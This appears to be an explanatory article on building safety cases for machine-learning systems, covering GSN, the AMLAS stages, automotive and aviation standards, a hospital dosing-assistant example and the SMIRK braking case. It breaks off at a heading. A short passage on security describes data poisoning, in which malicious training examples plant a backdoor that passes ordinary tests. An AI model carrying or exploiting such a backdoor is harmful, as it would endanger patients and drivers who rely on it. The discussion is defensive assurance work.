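# Safety cases for machine-learning systems: from the model to the whole pipeline

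## What a safety case is and what the pipeline contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and offshore oil platforms, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without one. The evidence can be test results, hazard analyses, design reviews or operating records, and the argument gives the reasons why that evidence is enough. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares the argument to the discussion in a research paper, where researchers interpret their findings and admit the limits.

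Engineers now also write safety cases for systems that use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples. Most of these published cases cover one trained model or the code immediately around it. A complete argument must also cover the data used to develop the model, any documents the model receives while it runs, and the equipment that carries its output to users.

### From reactors to software

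The practice began in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces its roots to the 1950s, and Sujan and Habli date its adoption across the British nuclear industry to 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Other industries followed after accidents of their own. The explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people, and the public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted the case primarily to assure the operators themselves that they had managed safety systematically, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

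This came from a change in how Britain regulated dangerous industries. Older rules listed the precautions a company had to take. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, describe two weaknesses of such lists: a company that takes every listed precaution has met its legal duty even if the precautions turn out to be inadequate, and the lists record best practice as of the year they were written. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has met it. This suits technologies that change quickly, but it relies much more on the quality of the company's argument.

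Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, extended the safety case from industrial plant to computer systems, starting from the observation that software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, in 1997 the UK Ministry of Defence issued the first standard that explicitly required a safety case for software. ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic safety in cars, also requires one. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers will have to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless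 vehicles* (2026), that they drive at least as well as a competent human.

### How the parts of the argument fit together

Many safety-case authors draw their arguments as diagrams. The usual notation in British defence work is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. It links claims, strategies, context, assumptions and evidence in a tree.

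Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers staff questions about medicine doses. A nurse types a question, search software finds the relevant passages in the hospital's approved documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. The hospital has fine-tuned the model, meaning it took an existing model and trained it further on its own examples. The two main hazards are that the assistant might give a wrong dose, or that it might give the right dose but leave out a needed warning, such as that patients with failing kidneys should receive less.

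In text form, the top of the hospital's argument could look like this:

```
CLAIM G1       The assistant is acceptably safe for answering
               staff questions about medicine doses from the
               hospital's approved documents.
  CONTEXT C1     Users are this hospital's doctors, nurses
                 and pharmacists.
  STRATEGY S1    Argue over each hazard on the list.
    CONTEXT C2     Hazard list:
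                   H1  the assistant gives a wrong dose
                   H2  the assistant leaves out a needed warning
    ASSUMPTION A1  The list contains every credible hazard.
    CLAIM G2       The risk from H1 is acceptably low.
      EVIDENCE E1    Pharmacists' review of answers to a set
                     of test questions.
    CLAIM G3       The risk from H2 is acceptably low.
                   (undeveloped)
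```

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. In GSN, claims are called "goals" and references to evidence are called "solutions". A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the claims beneath it, so S1 explains why G2 and G3 together are supposed to support G1. Context defines the terms used and their scope. An assumption is a statement that authors deliberately leave unsupported. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), forbids loops in the lines of support, because a claim would then help to prove itself. Authors can mark a claim as undeveloped, as with G3 here, which at least makes the gap visible.

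The hospital's tree is a claim that if G2 and G3 are true, so is G1. A reviewer could object at several points. Staff may come to depend on the assistant and be slow to find a dose when it stops working, a hazard that is neither H1 nor H2. If that hazard is credible, A1 is false and the step from G2 and G3 to G1 fails, however good the evidence for G2 and G3. E1 also looks thin. The reviewer would want to know who chose the test questions and whether they resemble the ones nurses ask on night shifts. The notation makes such objections easier to raise but cannot settle them. SCSC warns that using GSN does not itself establish that an argument is true.

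### Why a trained model is harder to argue about

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft manufacturers combine several methods to verify conventional software to a very high standard. One tool proves that individual functions meet their written contracts, completing about 95% of the proof steps automatically. Another checks whole programs, up to a few million lines long, for run-time errors such as invalid memory access. A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness then translates the code without introducing new errors. These methods all depend on having a written text to check, either a specification or source code whose meaning the programming language defines.

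These tools have much less to work on with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data and nobody has a full written specification to compare it with. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, which is correct if it agrees everywhere with the true function $g$, but $g$ is usually unknown. Engineers train a model to find "No Entry" signs largely because they cannot write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show one. The training examples therefore serve as part of the specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) concludes that the data encode the requirements, so any argument about the model has to cover the data explicitly. If the training images contain no snow-covered signs, the requirement to recognise them is missing from the data,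 even if the project's documents include it.

Some requirements can still be written as checkable rules. The hospital can require every answer to name its source document, and a short program can check that. But the hospital cannot write an equally checkable rule for "includes every warning this nurse needs". Proofs about the code are also of limited help. A proof that the program running a neural network never divides by zero gives no reason to think the network reads signs correctly.

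The nature of failure differs too. Software guidelines in aviation deliberately avoid failure probabilities, Pai explains, and rely on a development process whose strictness rises with the severity of the possible harm. He argues that trained components will need numerical targets as well. A model that no longer learns gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so its mistakes are repeatable. Chance comes in through the inputs:

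$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ turns up in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose a sign detector fails only on images with low sun. At an airport where those make up 1% of images its failure probability is 1%, and at one where they make up 5% it is 5%, with exactly the same model. Bishop and Bloomfield made the same point about ordinary programs in 1995. (A language model that picks its words partly at random does not always repeat its mistakes. For such a model the 0 or 1 becomes a probability of error on each input.)

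A failure probability therefore means little until the engineers specify which inputs they expect. They do this by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a car, these include road type, speed and weather. Pai uses the term more narrowly, to mean the description of a model's possible inputs. The hospital's equivalent would list the wards, medicines and kinds of question the assistant covers.

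Car standards have changed in the same way. ISO 26262 concentrates on faults, but a camera detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in the car is faulty. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to AI, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

Language models add a further difficulty. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and retrieved documents it receives. They acknowledge that older safety cases already handled probabilities, human operators and gradual change, but argue that much more of the uncertainty now remains after the design is finished. This seems right for the hospital's assistant,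 where changing one approved document can change an answer even if the model stays the same.

### The four stages of the pipeline

The pipeline consists of the steps that produce and run the part of the system containing the model. Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a model into data management, learning, verification and deployment. For a system like the hospital's, it is more useful to treat verification as a source of evidence about every stage and to separate document search from the rest of deployment, which again gives four stages.

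| Stage | What happens | What it produces | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People collect, clean and label examples, and add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to gather | Training data and verification data | Dose questions with answers that pharmacists have checked |
| Training | Engineers choose a type of model and its settings, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training data | A trained model | The fine-tuned language model |
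| Retrieval | Software finds documents at run time and gives them to the model along with the user's question | A set of passages for one question | Passages from the approved documents |
| Serving | Computers run the model for users | The output that users receive, and logs | An answer on the ward's screen, and a record of it |

The data stage produces two sets because a model can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. The verification set is test data that the developers do not see, and an independent team uses it only for the check before release. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish this check from the frequent testing that developers do during training to tune the model. They add that the verification set can include cases chosen to probe a weakness.

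A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. To serve it to a nurse, somebody has to choose the hardware and the numerical format in which the computer stores those numbers. Somebody also has to write the standing instructions that accompany each question, set up filters that block some answers, decide which requests go to which model, and install monitors. Each choice can affect the answer, and the hospital may make several of them after the pharmacists have finished testing.

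Many systems have no retrieval stage. A car's camera detector identifies what is in images without looking anything up, so its safety case needs claims only about data, training and serving. Where retrieval exists, it runs again for each question, so tests before release can only sample what it will do.

### Claims about a model, a component and a system

"The model is safe" can mean several things, which Pai's example helps to separate. He analyses an emergency braking system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead and a neural network classifies each image. Further code collects 12 results and confirms a sign if enough are positive. A controller then alerts the crew.

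A claim about the model covers only the network, for example how often it misses a sign in a single image. A claim about the component covers the network and the code and hardware around it, for example how often the component fails to confirm a sign after all 12 images. A claim about the system covers everything that affects the harm, including the controller, the aircraft and the pilots, who are also supposed to watch for signs. Where the component ends is partly a choice. Pai counts the confirming code as part of the component, but it was part of the controller in the earlier study he took the example from.

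Pai works down through these levels. Losing the alert is a minor failure by aviation standards, since the pilots remain the main safeguard, and the tolerable rate is one in a thousand flight hours. For failures caused by missed signs, Pai takes a limit of 4 in 10,000 flights from the earlier study's fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones. He halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. The accuracy the network needs can be worked out only once this limit is set, so even a high accuracy figure does not show by itself that the model is good enough for the aircraft.

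In the hospital, the model is the fine-tuned language model, and the component is that model plus the search software, instructions and filters. The system also includes the approved documents, the ward's other computers and the staff who act on the answers. Even if the model correctly copies the dose from every passage it receives, the system can give a nurse a wrong dose if the search finds an outdated guideline that nobody removed.

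Hospitals have already met this problem with simpler technology. Smart infusion pumps check drug delivery rates against a digital drug library, which the hospital's own team may have written. Sujan and Habli give the example of doctors who confuse drug concentrations because the libraries are not standardised. This could happen even if every pump worked as designed. For machine learning, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) reports the same principle from AMLAS, a York method for building a component's safety case. Under AMLAS, the safety argument has meaning only within the wider system and its setting.

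Sujan and Habli explain that in England, one standard requires manufacturers of health software to produce a clinical safety case, and another requires the same of organisations that use the software. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model and uses it on its wards would plausibly have to meet both standards.

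## How a safety claim is divided by stage of development

A good result from one large test of the finished assistant would be encouraging evidence for the hospital's claim about wrong doses. But a reviewer could not tell from it whether the test questions were too close to the training examples, or whether the ward computers run the same version of the model that the pharmacists tested. Engineers therefore split the claim by stage of development, because different people work on each stage and leave different records. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) does this, and takes its four requirements on data from the life-cycle survey by Ashmore and colleagues.

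### Four requirements on data

Ashmore and colleagues list the properties that evidence should establish for each of the four life-cycle stages in their survey. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

Relevant data match the intended use. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car meant for British roads. Data can also lose relevance through leakage, when training examples contain information that the system will not have in use. For example, patients already diagnosed may have distinctive identification numbers, and a model can learn to recognise the number instead of the disease.

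Completeness is how well the examples cover the inputs the model could receive. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish inputs that occur in normal use, inputs that appear when another part of the system fails, and inputs that an attacker prepares. For a camera, a fly on the lens is normal use, while a cracked lens is a failure. In the hospital, a test set of tidy questions would omit a nurse's misspelling of a medicine (normal use), a passage that faulty search software has cut in half (a failure), and a false guideline that somebody planted among the approved documents (an attack).

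Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of examples in the data set. If almost all the people in it are between 20 and 40, a model meant for all ages may do badly on younger and older people. Counting is enough to reveal the imbalance, but Ashmore and colleagues regard working out its effect on the model and correcting for it as open problems. Balance can also conflict with realism, since a realistic sample of ordinary traffic contains very few of the rarest road signs.

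Accuracy covers poor sensors and wrong labels. Some cases have no clearly correct label. For example, people may disagree about whether to label somebody walking astride a bicycle as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

In 2019 the survey listed 11 open challenges in managing data, including measuring how fully a data set covers the conditions of use and showing that artificial examples resemble real ones. The hospital therefore cannot show by measurement alone that its data are complete, so it has to argue that the known gaps are tolerable, and a reviewer may disagree.

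### The six AMLAS stages

AMLAS adds two stages, scoping and safety requirements, before the survey's four. The full process produces 34 artifacts, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian braking system. Six are blank GSN argument patterns that York supplies, and six are the project's completed versions of them. The other 22 are requirements, descriptions, data sets, logs, test results and the model.

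| Stage | Top claim | Claims beneath it | Main artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment | The model meets them; they still hold after deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component; allocated requirements |
| Safety requirements | The model meets the allocated requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation; the model meets them for performance and robustness | Requirements on the model; results of checking the translation |
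| Data management | The data for development and verification are sufficient | The data requirements are adequate; the data meet them | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data log; validation results |
| Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The chosen model passes internal tests; its type, parameters and development process are appropriate | The model; development log; internal test results |
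| Model verification | The model meets each safety requirement | Tests, proofs or both support this; the verifiers worked independently of the developers | Verification results and log |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | They hold after integration; they continue to hold in operation | Test scenarios; integration results; log of erroneous behaviour |

These arguments do not form a simple chain. In outline, they fit together like this:

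```
The component meets its safety requirements        scoping
  The model meets them                             safety requirements
    The requirements on the model are valid
    The model meets the requirements on it         verification
      confidence in the data                       data management
      confidence in the model's development        model learning
  The requirements still hold in the system        deployment
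```

Hawkins and colleagues attach the data and learning arguments at what they call assurance claim points. Verification results show whether the model meets a requirement, and the two arguments give reasons to trust the model's data and development. If the model fails its tests, the claim fails even if the data were good. If it passes but was trained on poor data, the claim still has support, but a reviewer would have reason to suspect that the tests missed something.

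Scoping starts from the hazards of the whole system. For a car approaching a crossing, the designers might require the machine-learning component to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. They can require less of the component if other equipment or a person provides a backup, but they have to allow for people trusting automated output too readily. If a hospital assumes that a pharmacist checks every answer from its machine-learning assistant, but night nurses act on the answers without that check, the hospital has set the assistant's requirements too low.

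The scoping claim fails if the component misses one of its allocated requirements in the stated environment. An error in the requirements is harder to catch at this stage, because AMLAS assumes the requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. The hospital's component could therefore satisfy its scoping claim while the assistant remained unsafe.

In the safety requirements stage, engineers turn such statements into numbers they can test. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a stop-sign detector. Engineers derive three requirements for the component from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the car's braking distance. The component should find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each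 sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would produce a false detection about every three seconds, so software later in the pipeline has to combine frames before the car brakes.

For the model, Hawkins replaces these three requirements with one score, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and how accurately the model places boxes around signs. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. A single score makes it easier to choose between models, but a model could improve its box placement, miss more signs and keep the same score. Hawkins therefore calls for a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and the claim fails if a model can reach 0.90 and still break one of them.

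Domain experts can review the translation, or engineers can test it by simulating a component that meets the numbers and seeing whether the system stays safe. They also have to consider which errors are dangerous, because a plain accuracy figure counts every mistake equally. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

During data management, the team writes requirements under the four headings from the survey and creates three data sets: development data for training and tuning the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and the verification data. The team also logs how it collected, changed and added to the examples.

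Completeness quickly becomes expensive. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. One image of each combination would take

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

images, and one image is little evidence about any combination. AMLAS allows gaps if the team finds them and explains why they are acceptable.

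The claim about data fails if the requirements omit something that matters or the data do not meet them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, though 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the same three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of by vote.

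The stop-sign example has some weak points here. Its 52,000 or so images come from German roads, although the car is for Britain. Hawkins has the team remove signs that Britain does not use. This makes the remaining images more relevant but does not add British signs that German roads lack. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to improve the balance. The requirement was an equal number of images of each British sign, so merging them changes what the model has to distinguish more than it fixes the data.

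### Why good data are not enough

Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. The AMLAS claim about data is therefore only that the data make it possible to build a model that meets them.

Problems can also arise in the later stages. Engineers can train many different models on the same examples by changing the type of model or its settings. Some will overfit, which means they learn accidental details of the training examples and do badly on new ones. In the stop-sign example, the team trains many candidates and uses the internal tests to select those that meet the requirements. Even a good candidate may then run on hardware that is too slow, or receive images from a camera that behaves differently.

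It is also hard to show that a suitable model is possible without building one. Before training, the hospital can offer expert reviews and statistics on its dose questions. These might convince a reviewer that the data contain what a model needs to learn, but only the later tests can determine whether the trained model learned it.

### From training to use

At the model learning stage, developers have to justify the type of model, its parameters and the training process, and show that the selected model passes the internal tests. The claim fails if, for example, they used the internal test data during training, because that would inflate the test result.

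Several models often meet the minimum requirements. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five candidates that all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten kinds of object, with each candidate better at a different kind. Choosing between them means deciding which mistakes are most dangerous, which may differ between a city and the countryside. The development log should record the reasoning. Much of the evidence at this stage is the developers' own account of their decisions, so a reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a bad decision even when it is well documented.

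In model verification, a separate team tries to make the model fail. The team's data should concentrate on difficult but realistic cases, such as fog and ice on a rainy day with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. Developers must not see these cases, because they could train the model to pass them without fixing the wider weakness.

AMLAS calls for tests, mathematical proofs or both for every safety requirement. Both methods have known gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts stopping distances and behaves safely at every tested value except three isolated points. The testers need more data around those points to learn where its behavior becomes unsafe. A proof can show that a network gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but this gives little idea of how the network behaves in rain.

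Hawkins reports a more meaningful result for the stop-sign detector, which keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a setting of 0.5. He wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The test can't show whether the detector meets this aim until someone matches the haze setting to real fog and compares its score with drivers' results.

The verification claim fails for a requirement if the model does not meet it or if the developers had access to the verification data. The claim also depends on two others that AMLAS names but does not develop: that the test equipment sufficiently resembles the equipment in use, and that any mathematical description used in a proof faithfully represents the trained model.

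At deployment, the team considers the whole system again. They put the model on its intended hardware, connect it to other equipment and run it through realistic scenarios, preferably on the real system. If they use a simulator, they need evidence that it is realistic enough. They also have to predict the model's likely errors and design the system to tolerate them.

A pedestrian detector might be right in only 80% of frames, for instance. The car could take a majority vote over several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a vote over five frames would be right with probability

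$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k}\approx 0.94.$$

However, successive frames are rarely independent. If a pedestrian's dark coat causes a detection error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next, so voting helps much less.

The system must also check that earlier assumptions still hold. If the team tested the detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. The deployment claim fails if the monitor does not detect the darkness or the driver is not ready to take over. Hawkins and colleagues want evidence for both the monitoring and the response.

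### Where AMLAS is thin for a whole pipeline

AMLAS focuses on offline supervised learning, where engineers train a model on labelled examples before release. It covers the model and the computing platform it runs on. It suits a road-sign detector well, but in several respects it fits the hospital's assistant less well.

The clearest gap is in retrieval, because the AMLAS claims about data concern examples for development and testing, while the assistant also receives new documents with every question. The hospital could treat each retrieved passage as an input and consider wrong passages in the deployment stage, where AMLAS requires the team to consider erroneous inputs. But it would have to write its own claims that the document collection is current, that the search finds the right passage, and that the passage still includes the warning. The four requirements on data are a reasonable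 starting point, since documents can also be irrelevant, incomplete or inaccurate.

Reused models are also a problem, because AMLAS requires a rationale for reusing a data set but has no comparable claim about a model that somebody else has trained. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, engineers start from a network that a company used in an autonomous truck, which he justifies by the similarity between the driving scenes. The data argument does not cover the images that the network was originally trained on. That may be acceptable for a detector that the team will retrain and test heavily. A hospital that adapts a large language model has a bigger problem, because it may have no access to most of the text the model was trained on. It then has to rely on the supplier's records and on tests of the finished model's behaviour.

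AMLAS addresses parts of serving, including hardware, delays, monitoring and the response to errors. It has no specific claims about the standing instructions, the filters, the numerical format or the routing of requests between models. The claim about test equipment is undeveloped, but if the pharmacists test the assistant on one server and nurses use a compressed version on another, the case needs an argument that the test results carry over.

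Hawkins and colleagues only partly address retraining. They require teams to repeat the deployment process whenever they update a component, and they expect engineers who find a problem at one stage to go back to another. But they give no rule for deciding which earlier evidence still holds after a change, so a team could redo anything from very little to everything after a small update, depending on how cautious it is.

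The requirements cover security only when it affects how dangerous the model's output could be. That is a sensible boundary for a safety case, but an attack may affect safety without being obvious in advance. Ashmore and colleagues warn that malicious training examples can create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs chosen by the attacker, so the model could pass ordinary tests. They recommend obtaining data from trusted sources and protecting it in transit, but they list detecting backdoors as an open challenge. Provenance records for documents and reused models would be a natural addition to the AMLAS artifacts.

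York has extended its guidance mostly in other directions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's current page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still presents the method in six stages and offers a software tool from 2022 that builds the safety case as engineers complete each stage. The page lists no extension for retrieval, pretrained models or language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* introduces AMLAS-RL, which adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error.

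Two other York methods cover more of the surrounding system. Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Guidance* pairs AMLAS with SACE, a method for autonomous systems in complex environments. The newer BIG argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") covers the technology and the people and organisations around it, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. Either could help the hospital connect its component to the rest of the ward. The hospital would still have to write the claims about documents and inherited models that are missing from AMLAS.

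### What standards require at each stage

AMLAS is voluntary guidance. Companies that make cars or aircraft also have to consider standards and regulators, whose documents divide the work differently.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is faulty, which ISO 26262 leaves out. Much of the standard concerns triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as heavy rain for a camera. It also separates hazardous scenarios that engineers already know about from those they have yet to discover. The 2022 edition is still current, although ISO's entry for the standard shows a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

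ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds detail on AI. It has separate clauses on data, verification, operation and software tools, and centres on an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600 as a non-prescriptive framework for the overarching safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites a 2023 edition of UL 4600.

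In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives that developers meet with evidence. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that the central part, learning assurance, corresponds to the controlled development process for conventional aircraft software. Developers define how people will use the system and the conditions in which the model will operate, then use those conditions to manage the data. An EASA research project examined how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises to new inputs (EASA, 2024). Its early findings contributed to the guidance.

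The table sets the AMLAS stages against the main demands of the four documents, with scoping and safety requirements in one row.

| Stage | ISO 21448 (2022) | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | UL 4600 (2023) | EASA guidance (Issue 02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specify the function, identify hazards and set limits for remaining risk | Refine the AI safety requirements and trace them to the vehicle's | No prescribed method | Define the intended use and operating conditions |
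| Data | No separate clause | Plan the data's life cycle; analyse how gaps could cause harm | No prescribed method | Use the operating conditions to manage data |
| Training | No separate clause; change the function where it is inadequate | Justify the technology and the confidence placed in tools | No prescribed method | Meet learning-assurance objectives |
| Verification | Evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Test components separately and together, with pass or fail criteria | No prescribed method | Give evidence that the model generalises and is robust |
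| Deployment | Watch for problems in use and resolve them | Collect field data; re-evaluate the argument; control retraining | Argue that fallback performance is adequate | Take account of whether AI assists people or cooperates with them |
| Safety case? | Argument framework, with no separate safety-case clause | Assurance argument for the AI parts | Yes, for the whole product | Evidence against objectives |

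UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 come closest to requiring a structured safety argument, though for different parts of the product. A carmaker could use an ISO/PAS 8800 argument about its camera detector inside a UL 4600 case for the whole vehicle. ISO describes ISO 21448 as a general argument framework, but the development work it sets out ends with an evaluation and a recommendation on release. ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, put its GSN examples and machine-learning guidance in informative annexes, which companies need not follow.

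Meeting EASA's objectives can produce much of the same evidence, although the objectives do not require a GSN-style safety case. A developer could build one from that evidence, but would have to add the reasoning that connects the individual objectives to the aircraft's safety.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some topics that AMLAS treats only briefly. Hawkins notes that developers must identify how the development equipment differs from the target equipment and assess how the differences could affect safety. They must also tell the vehicle's safety team about conditions in which the AI does not meet its requirements. The specification's clause on operation includes retraining and renewed approval. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. A team that assigns these documents to different departments could easily overlook an attack that changes the training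 data and causes a hazard months later.

EASA is still developing its aviation guidance. Issue 02 of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), with comments due by August 12, 2026, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. EASA is also turning Issue 02 into formal rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second for 2026.

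For cars, a difficulty remains at the first stage because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. AMLAS makes a similar assumption about its allocated requirements. A company could follow either document carefully and still have strong evidence for an error rate that nobody has connected to the risk of a crash.

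## A published case for a pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built it because there was no open machine-learning driving system with a safety case for researchers to study. They followed AMLAS and published the resulting safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent it.

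The results tables are detailed enough for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic, and most of the team's conclusions still hold after this check. The main exception concerns a monitor that prevents false alarms but also makes the car ignore some pedestrians it had already detected.

The safety case covers only the new risks that machine learning brings, although it is called "complete". RISE, the research institute that led the project, assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, offers no assurance for outside software tools, and warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

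### How the car decides to brake

The simulated car is an Audi A4 with a radar and one forward-facing camera. It drives on empty rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian can appear, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The team chose this very small operational design domain so that it could finish the whole argument.

Braking takes five steps:

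1. The radar finds an object. Software calculates how soon the car would hit it if both kept their current speed and direction, and continues only if the answer is less than four seconds.
2. A detector called YOLOv5, an open-source neural network, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image and draws a box around any it finds.
3. An out-of-distribution monitor, which is a second trained model, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
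4. Hand-written rules reject physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If all the checks agree, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the machine-learning component. The monitor receives only what the detector has already marked as a pedestrian, so it can cancel a false alarm but cannot find anyone the detector missed. Suppose the detector misses a fraction $m$ of pedestrians, and the monitor wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of those it finds. Leaving the rules aside, the component then misses

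$$m + (1-m)\,r$$

of them, which can never be less than $m$. Adding the monitor can therefore reduce false alarms but never misses, and the safety case has to show that the exchange is worth making.

### From two hazards to numerical limits

The team held a workshop to identify hazards and settled on two. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

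The car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This one system requirement covers both hazards, and the table follows each half of it through the case.

| Step | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirement | Identify every pedestrian once a collision is less than four seconds away | Reject false detections that do not resemble the training data |
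| Numerical limit | Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | No more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain | Use only objects that could appear there |
| Training | Train the detector on simulated people | Set the detector's threshold and train the monitor |
| Verification | 3.2% missed | 0.015% false positives per image |
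| Deployment | The car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios | The car did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with other objects |

The component must also find 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, place them within 50 cm of their true position and process at least ten images a second. It must recognise people in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. The team added the requirements on size and appearance after a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately and then compared their findings.

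The numbers are less closely connected to the hazards than the table suggests. The team adapted most of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2020). It took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and based the limits on misses and false positives on other earlier research. It tested whether 93% was feasible and checked the four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds. Pai worked from a tolerable number of accidents for his airport sign detector, but nobody derived the 7% here that way. The case can therefore show that the component meets its limits without showing that those limits make the car safe enough.

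A plausible reason for the much stricter limit on false positives is that ghost braking is a danger SMIRK itself creates, whereas if SMIRK fails to brake, the driver is in the same position as in a car without it. This reasoning is weaker if drivers come to rely on the system and pay less attention to the road.

### Keeping the simulated people apart

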